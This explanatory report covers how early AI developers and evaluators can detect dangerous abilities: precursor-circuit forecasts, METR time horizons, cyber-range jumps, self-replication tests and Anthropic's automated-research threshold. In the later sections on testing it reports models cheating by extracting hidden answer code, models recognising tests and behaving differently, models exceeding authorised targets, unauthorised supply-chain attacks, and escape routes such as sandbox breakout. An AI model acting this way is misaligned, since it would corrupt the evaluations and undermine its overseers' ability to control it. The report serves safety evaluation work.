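All 30 models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing step 6,525 would have been off by at most 875 steps. Forecasts based on the precursor were more accurate. Howe used half the runs to set a forecast range 300 steps wide, and each of the other 15 models learned to copy within its range. Without changing the rule, Howe then applied it once to two new kinds of run. It was right for all 10 wider models trained on less repetition, and for 9 out of 10 models trained on a different invented language. Six more blocked runs produced no false alarms.

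### A precursor can form for another reason

The first language made the test easier than Howe had expected. In that language, a previous-token head was useful only for copying, so it never formed in the runs without repetition. To try to trigger false alarms, Howe designed another language in which the next token depends partly on the previous one, so the head is useful even to a model that can't learn to copy. In all ten blocked runs with this language, the head formed and the alarm went off.

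The precursors of dangerous abilities are probably more like those in the trap language. Apollo's example of a precursor to sabotage was the ability to edit code, which developers want their models to have anyway.

To avoid false alarms, Howe sounded the alarm only if the precursor and a measurable improvement at copying appeared in the same test. Each signal alone gave false alarms, but the combination gave none in either language. In the trap language, it also put all ten successful runs in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) offers a reason to measure both. Early in training, a model's outputs can understate what it already represents internally, but measuring only its internals would overstate what it can express.

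With a suitable signal for each language, Howe counted no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but this result is consistent with an actual rate of up to about 9%. At that rate, if only 5% of runs led to a dangerous ability and the alarm caught them all, about six in ten alarms would be false.

### How long the warning lasts

The lead of 975 steps turned out to depend on how fast the models learned. When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the gap between alarm and ability became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant point, about 84% of the way from the start of training to the emergence of the ability. So

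time of emergence ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

Howe found this pattern after the fact, then tested it by predicting that new models would learn to copy at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. Howe trained five models at a new learning rate, and all five learned to copy within that range. Nobody knows why the proportion is so stable, or whether it would be the same for other abilities.

If the rule held for a large model and the alarm sounded on day 50 of training, the ability would probably appear around day 60, but it could appear as early as day 55 or 56. An alarm on day 10 might come only one day before the ability appears. Warnings this short leave far too little time to develop a new safeguard, but a company that had agreed in advance what to do could pause the run.

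*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) found a similar proportion in publicly available models and proposed an explanation, comparing an ability to a crystal, which forms only when several parts come together at once. Removing one necessary part from a model left a median of 17% of the ability, whereas between 50% and 83% would have remained if each part had contributed an equal share. This would explain why tests of behaviour give so little warning, since a model missing one part performs almost as badly as a model with none.

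In Dong's theory, the rate at which an ability forms falls exponentially with the number of parts, K:

rate ∝ e^(−βK)

The constant β measures how much each extra part slows things down. If the precursor is a single part and other conditions are equal, then on average

time of emergence ÷ time of precursor = e^(β(K−1))

Dong used five Pythia models to estimate this ratio for copying, which has two parts. The estimate was 1.241, which puts the precursor 81% of the way to emergence. Keeping the ratio fixed, Dong then predicted when six other Pythia models would learn to copy, with a median error of 5%.

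Those six models were closely related to the first five, so this was a fairly easy test. Howe found that five sets of Pythia models all learned to copy after about the same amount of training, so a forecaster who ignored the precursor and predicted that amount might have done well too. Two other results are more persuasive. OLMo, a model from a different family, had a ratio of 1.244, and when Dong replaced the precursor with 200 randomly chosen heads, the predictions were no better than guesses.

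For an ability with four parts, the ratio was about 2.1, so the precursor appeared less than halfway to emergence. Complex abilities might therefore give proportionally more warning, although Dong directly measured only abilities with two to four parts.

But the date may be harder to predict for such abilities. In Dong's experiments, when the final step was very unlikely, the ability was about equally likely to emerge at any moment. If the average wait were 100 days, there would be a one in ten chance of the ability emerging within 11 days. A developer might get an earlier alarm but have little idea how much time was left.

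### Fewer false alarms, more missed transitions

Howe developed these methods on 466 runs of grokking, a network's delayed jump to a general rule. One monitor combined several measurements and gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay before the jump. It raised no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure, partly because it checked the overall size of the network's weights, which in ordinary runs had to be in a certain range before the network could learn the rule.

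Howe then tried the monitor on runs with a changed training recipe, which kept the weights at a size where no ordinary run had succeeded. These networks still learned the rule, but the monitor lost its warning time because the check that had prevented false alarms now made it miss transitions. A simpler probe that tested only for the useful internal structure still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms.

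This is a serious problem for AI developers, who constantly change their training recipes. Even changing the data in the middle of a run can invalidate a forecast. In one of Dong's experiments, models learned to copy in all ten runs after Dong switched them to data with enough repetition, and never without the switch.

Howe avoided part of the problem by basing the acceptable range of weight sizes on an understanding of why size mattered, instead of fitting it to past runs. The resulting monitor still gave a warning 12,400 steps ahead under the changed recipe. But a developer can do this only for an ability whose mechanism somebody already understands.

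Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) met a related difficulty with larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters) in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Training a model on a narrow topic, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. To watch for this, the researchers measured internal changes along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking.

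On new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous saved versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm at or before the point where the model's behaviour crossed the danger threshold, though an alarm exactly at that point gives no warning time.

Most of these runs trained only a small set of added weights. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights, the overall size of the internal change levelled off within ten steps, so it no longer showed how far the model had moved towards misalignment. They say a monitor may need recalibrating if the model's design, the training method or the length of training changes.

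A monitor that didn't depend on any known mechanism would be especially valuable for dangers nobody has studied yet. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) proposed spectral warnings, which are computed from the spectrum of a matrix describing the network and don't require identifying a circuit. They tested these warnings on four kinds of transition, but Howe points out that they didn't report lead times or false-alarm rates.

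Howe's spectral probe shows why those figures matter. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a new test it also gave warnings on blocked runs. It turned out to be mainly detecting the changes Howe had made to the training. Hennick and Corlouer's measure may not have this fault, but checking would require a test with blocked runs.

### Forecasts made before the run

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, forecast the same copying skill without looking inside the model at all. They used the batch size B and the context size C (the length of each text in tokens):

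steps until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens in each batch, this gives about 2,800 steps. The correlation between predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, was 0.986 for models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

A developer can make this forecast before training starts, long before any precursor appears. But the formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so Howe couldn't have used it to predict which of the 30 models would learn first. Aoyama and colleagues also had to watch the skill form under many settings before they could write the formula, something no one can do for an ability that no model has yet acquired.

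Snell, Wallace and colleagues designed an older method for that case in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They took models that did no better than chance on a task and fine-tuned them on examples of it. The ability then appeared in weaker models than usual, and the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They extrapolated this pattern back to almost no examples to estimate how good a model would have to be to do the task without fine-tuning.

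The method could forecast an ability up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute for a broad set of exam questions and 3.9 times ahead for school mathematics, but only about twice ahead for common-sense questions and judgements of grammar. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a 4.3-fold increase takes eight months, and a 1.9-fold increase, the worst result, takes three and a half. Even the best result is smaller than the sixfold buffer that Anthropic gave up.

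Snell and colleagues also warned that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes later methods that extrapolate up to about twenty times the training compute. But these methods predict a model's loss on a dataset, and that loss alone doesn't show whether the model has gained a particular ability.

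| Method | What the forecaster needs | When the forecast is available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe | A known precursor and many similar runs | About 84% of the way to emergence | 39 of 40 test runs within the forecast range |
| Dong | A known precursor and earlier models of the same family | About 81% of the way, for copying | Median error of 5% on six models |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Earlier runs with many different settings | Before training | Correlation of 0.986 |
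| Snell and colleagues | Weaker models and examples of the task | Before anyone trains the stronger model | Two to four times the compute ahead |

### What developers of frontier models lack

Howe doesn't claim the method is ready for the most advanced models. The main obstacle is that nobody has identified the precursor circuits of dangerous autonomy, which may not have any distinct enough to monitor. Autonomy probably combines many skills, unlike copying, which is a single skill with two known parts.

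Researchers usually find a precursor by taking a model that already has the ability and examining versions saved earlier in its training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings comes from such retrospective studies. This method doesn't help a developer whose model is the first to acquire a dangerous ability, unless a weaker model has already acquired a simpler form of it.

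Companies also train each frontier model only once. Howe needed 15 runs to set the width of the forecast range, and training a frontier model that many times would cost too much. A single run may also be unusual, since some models succeed at a task that others of the same size never learn. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that some models begin to succeed at sizes well below those at which most do. A company's model could therefore gain a dangerous ability earlier than forecasts based on typical runs would suggest.

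Smaller models could supply the missing runs, and Howe thinks a library of blocked runs is the most practical thing companies can take from the research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the closest precedent for blocking a dangerous ability. Researchers removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge.

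Identifying what text a developer should remove to block autonomy is much harder. Planning, programming and correcting mistakes appear throughout the data, and a model trained without them would differ from the real one in so many ways that it would make a poor comparison. A mixture of data that blocks an ability in a small model might also fail to block it in a larger one. In Dong's experiments, the share of repeated text a model needed to learn copying fell from about 27% at 70 million parameters to about 17% at 410 million.

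Finally, the models in these tests were very small. Howe did all the work on one consumer graphics card, and Dong's largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. Both studied models learning to predict text, whereas frontier models also go through long periods of reinforcement learning, in which they practise acting on their own.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts can work at that stage too. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Abahana and colleagues (2026) used measurements taken during reinforcement learning from human feedback to predict later reward hacking, in which a model gets high rewards while its answers get worse for users. Their predictions scored 0.82, where guessing would score about 0.5. But reward hacking is a fault in how a model pursues rewards, and nobody has yet published a comparable forecast of when a model will become able to act autonomously.

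## How soon do autonomy tests register a new ability?

Without a reliable forecast, a developer learns what a model can do alone by giving it tasks and seeing which ones it finishes. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human.

### How METR measures a time horizon

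METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a curve to each model's results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The number α reflects the model's overall ability, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

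Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and β is 0.6. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is 1.39, so the tasks have to be 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or 2.3, doublings shorter. This makes the model's 80% horizon two hours. Horizons also depend on the choice of curve. In March 2026, METR estimated that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

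A ten-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, based on how long it takes people, not how long a model works alone. AI agents usually finish much faster than people do. The ten hours is also the time for people new to the task, so someone who knew the project well might need far less.

A model with a given 50% horizon can succeed every time on some tasks of about that length and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If longer tasks follow the same pattern, then by the time a model reached a threshold set at a 50% horizon of one week, it could already do some week-long tasks every time.

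### A shorter doubling time

In March 2025, METR estimated that the longest time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

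No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when METR published new measurements that included longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The table shows what each estimate means for a company that sets an alarm at a one-week horizon and thinks the danger begins at four weeks.

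| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from one week to four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 14 months |
| 4.3 months | 6.9-fold | 8.6 months |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 7.2 months |

A company that planned its safeguards around the first estimate would have about half the time it expected.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the faster pace to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. On three of the four measures Epoch examined, including METR's, progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among others. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

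Estimates for cyberattacks changed even more abruptly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes its own time horizon estimates for cybersecurity tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Newer models then beat the February projection as well.

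### When a model outgrows the test

In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Five tasks are far too few for a reliable estimate. A model with a 50% chance of solving each one has a three in eight chance of solving at least four or at most one, which would make it look much stronger or weaker than it is. The top of the interval for Mythos Preview is 6.5 times the bottom, which is nearly a year of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months. A company with a 40-hour threshold couldn't have told from this test whether the model had crossed it.

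METR anticipated this problem in January, when it wrote that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Ten months later, it released a suite with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

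Adding longer tasks lets a suite measure greater abilities but makes the human completion times less certain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the human times in the older suite were experts' estimates rather than measurements. Faisal reports that most of the times in the new suite are estimates. This is understandable, since measuring them would require METR to pay several experts to spend weeks on each task.

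ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated errors in the human task times. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend is therefore a better guide than any single horizon, although a threshold policy has to be applied to individual models.

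Models have also reached or nearly reached the maximum score on other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. A stronger successor can hardly score higher, so these tests can't give warning of its new abilities.

### Jumps between successive models

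On 14 January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon at about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why that forecast already looked much too low. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with the seven to eight hours expected from the usual trend. The size of the jump is uncertain, however, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

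Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into, have produced sharper jumps. On an AISI range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. A later version finished in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and was the first model to solve a range that simulates an industrial control system. On the company network, a count of completed attacks would have stayed at zero until Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway on average.

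GPT-6 Astra brought another jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, including planning and recovering from failures. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra.

Irregular also tested how well the two models could find and exploit unknown flaws in real systems:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
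|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These are large gains, but GPT-5.6 Sol clearly had some of the ability already. Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so this test can still register a stronger model.

On 7 August, OpenAI warned about Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still an upcoming model. METR had reported on GPT-5.6 Sol only six weeks earlier, so test results for the strongest available model can be out of date within weeks.

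### Did Mythos Preview break the trend?

A single surprising model might be a one-off or the start of faster progress. Anthropic faced this question in April 2026. On its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its best models had been gaining 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only one point above the trend, which was within the usual error.

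Opus 4.7's place on the old line doesn't show that progress at the frontier had returned to normal, because Opus is a smaller family of models than Mythos. Nine days was also far too short for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to Opus 4.7. However, a larger model could have produced the whole jump without any lasting change of pace, and Anthropic attributed the jump to human work.

Fitting new trend lines also left it unclear whether the pace of progress had doubled, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research specifies. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change of pace began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6.

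In November, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR rejected the idea that Mythos was only a one-off jump. dprkay (2026) replied in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the published points quite well.

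So the pace probably did rise, though perhaps by less than METR's central estimate. Establishing even that took seven months and several more models. Progress has to continue at the new pace for a while before anyone can distinguish a change of trend from one unusually good model.

### Why tests register an ability late

Testers may fail to bring out an ability that a model has, often because they limit how much computing power an agent may use on each task. AISI found in 2026 that raising these limits changed the measured ability of models and how fast the frontier seemed to move. It allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt when measuring the cyber time horizon, while some attempts on the 32-step range used up to 100 million. A company that uses a model for its own research may use more tokens than either, so the model could reach the danger level in daily use while tests still place it well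 below that level.

Tests also take time, and evaluators can't test everything. A time horizon measurement takes METR at least one to two weeks, mostly because software breaks and people have to check suspicious results. In mid-2026, METR listed Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a measurement. It published its figure for Mythos Preview a month after Anthropic announced the model.

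Outsiders may learn of a new ability later than the company does. METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, before the model's release, and they became public on 9 November. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow by about a third in those seven weeks. METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers, but based this partly on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic. As ready-made tests run out, evaluators depend more on what the company tells them.

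More frequent tests won't help if a model recognises them and behaves differently. In November 2026, METR reported on 19 tests of alignment, which examine how a model chooses to behave, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a temptation looked planted. Telling the two kinds apart differs slightly from telling a test from real use, but a fake-looking setting is a good clue for both. AISI found that an agent in a sealed test environment could identify the institute by name, infer who was operating it and reconstruct part of its research history.

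A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal that it has recognised a test. In audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs of unspoken recognition in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned recognising a test in 1.1%. Unspoken recognition makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of safety, which matters most when testing for sabotage. These findings don't show that a model has deliberately hidden an ability.

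Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much results can depend on the setting. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A company that ran only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra no longer exceeded its authorisation. Astra's ability to recognise tests might explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differed.

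### When tests exaggerate

Tests can also make a model look closer to dangerous autonomy than it is. METR asked software maintainers to review code that AI agents had written and that had passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

The gap is wider for work that requires judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the tests useful. Models had improved, though, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Opus 5.5. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard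 expected of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated time horizons from data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the models' general scores and employees may hand over some tasks that no model or person could do, but only a very large error could account for the whole gap.

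This is a good reason to expect benchmarks to give false alarms about automated research, because choosing what to study is a large part of the job. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attack that works does damage even if its code is too clumsy for a maintainer to accept.

Cheating can distort a result in either direction, and AISI found it in all of its cyber tests. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. According to Metavert, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Scoring cheating as failure is reasonable in a programming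 test, but a model that can break into its own test has shown an ability that a safety team should worry about.

### A scale without equal steps

To set a safety buffer, a company needs a scale that measures how far apart two levels of capability are. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists for AI. One degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but one more point on a benchmark may reflect a trivial improvement or an enormous one. On this view, a test can show which of two models is better but not by how much.

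Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data supports part of this argument. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A company that set a buffer of three doublings when models were at three minutes would have had far less protection than one that set the same buffer when they were at 30 minutes.

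Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they found that above 30 minutes, equal multiples of the horizon were close to equal steps. That makes Lewis's conclusion look too strong for the range METR has measured well. But nobody knows whether the pattern continues into tasks of several weeks, where the dangerous levels may lie. An ordering is enough to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold, but a buffer also depends on how far below it the model is, which these scales measure worst.

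### What a self-replication test could warn of

Self-replication requires several abilities, though its threshold seems clearer than one for general ability because a model either can or can't keep copies of itself running without help. The model has to get out of its test environment or obtain its own weights, find computers to run on, pay for them and avoid being shut down. AISI published RepliBench in 2025 to detect such abilities as they emerge, and SandboxEscapeBench in 2026 to test whether agents can break out of isolated environments.

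These abilities are precursors in Apollo's sense, so testing them separately can give early warning, but only if the scores are recent. The 2025 results are for models that are now several generations old, and Mythos Preview has since completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A model could find somewhere to run by breaking into other people's computers, so older models' failure to find somewhere to run is no longer reassuring.

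A high score would be a warning that a model might escape its developer's control, after which the developer could no longer stop it by switching off its own machines. It wouldn't show that the model would try to escape without being told to. A low score reveals little about sabotage or automated research inside a company, because a model there doesn't need to steal its weights or pay for computers. The company already runs it on company machines and gives it the access it needs for its work.

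## What happened when companies neared their AI research thresholds?

On 5 November 2026, METR published its view that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold for automated AI research by 15 July. Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. The case is a good test of whether such thresholds warn in time, because METR examined the company's private data while the company was still deciding whether it had met the threshold.

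### A threshold for the pace of research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the February report. Anthropic meets the new threshold if it has a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the criteria for the pace route. For the threshold to apply, the company must "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year, so a forecast can trigger it before there are results. The company has to compare the pace with both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress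 even more if it continues.

Anthropic notes that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling its researchers' productivity. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for ninefold growth overall. Doubling the pace means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

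Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra research labour this would take. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if labour and experiments matter equally, then

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times, which would take four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the faster pace for several months takes even more labour, perhaps ten times as much as before.

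These are rough figures from a simple model, but they show that the pace route signals automation late. By the time overall progress has doubled, AI may have been making individual researchers several times faster for months. The signal can still come early relative to any catastrophe.

### The case for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's tests of research ability were becoming too easy for its models well before the pace of progress became an issue. In November 2025, *wunan's shortform* relayed a warning that models were already close to the maximum score on all of them. Heavy users of Anthropic's models had reported a median doubling of their productivity. The warning's writer suspected these reports were inflated, but thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon.

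In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out. Its first Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of people who used Opus 4.6.

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's most important objection was that the argument didn't account for the possibility that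 AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. Anthropic was therefore probably right about Opus 4.6, but some of the best evidence became available only after the model was in use. METR recommended that Anthropic improve its surveys and report more leading indicators.

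### Just below two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. It assessed the company's models as of 15 July, 30 days earlier, the longest gap the policy allows. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, and that models had saturated its best task-based tests.

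The public report said AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says Anthropic was less sure in that version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used numbers in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

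A 1.97-fold acceleration falls below the threshold of 2, but nobody could measure the difference. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 76-fold in a year at 1.97, instead of 81-fold at 2. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic had a reason for caution besides the number. Zinner reports that the company was fairly confident the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, though it believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. The threshold is about acceleration due to automation, but hiring or extra computing power can also speed up research.

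METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what METR called its "early warning threshold". These views are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company hadn't yet crossed the threshold in July.

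### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR published a longer study on the same day, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's researchers, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

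The data covered models that Anthropic had never released. To place these on the same timeline as the others, METR used the day most employees got access to each one. However, METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

The study's main finding was that improvement since October 2025 had been roughly twice as fast as in the 19 months before. Most of the team agreed, but not all, and a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion is narrower because it applies only to well-specified tasks. AI may have improved more slowly at work with no clear right answer.

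The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace could be above or below twice the earlier rate. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

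When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the Anthropic-only estimate could be the better guide.

Mowshowitz argues that only the data on unreleased models rule out the idea that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump. Outsiders who relied on public releases therefore had weaker evidence of acceleration than the company did.

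### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people now tried many more ideas, including experiments that took a day or two to set up, which they used to skip. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

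An 80% share easily satisfies the requirement that automation explain a substantial part of the doubling. But if the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI has made progress 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be. On a strict reading, which compares current progress with progress without AI, Anthropic would then fall short of the threshold even at METR's central estimate.

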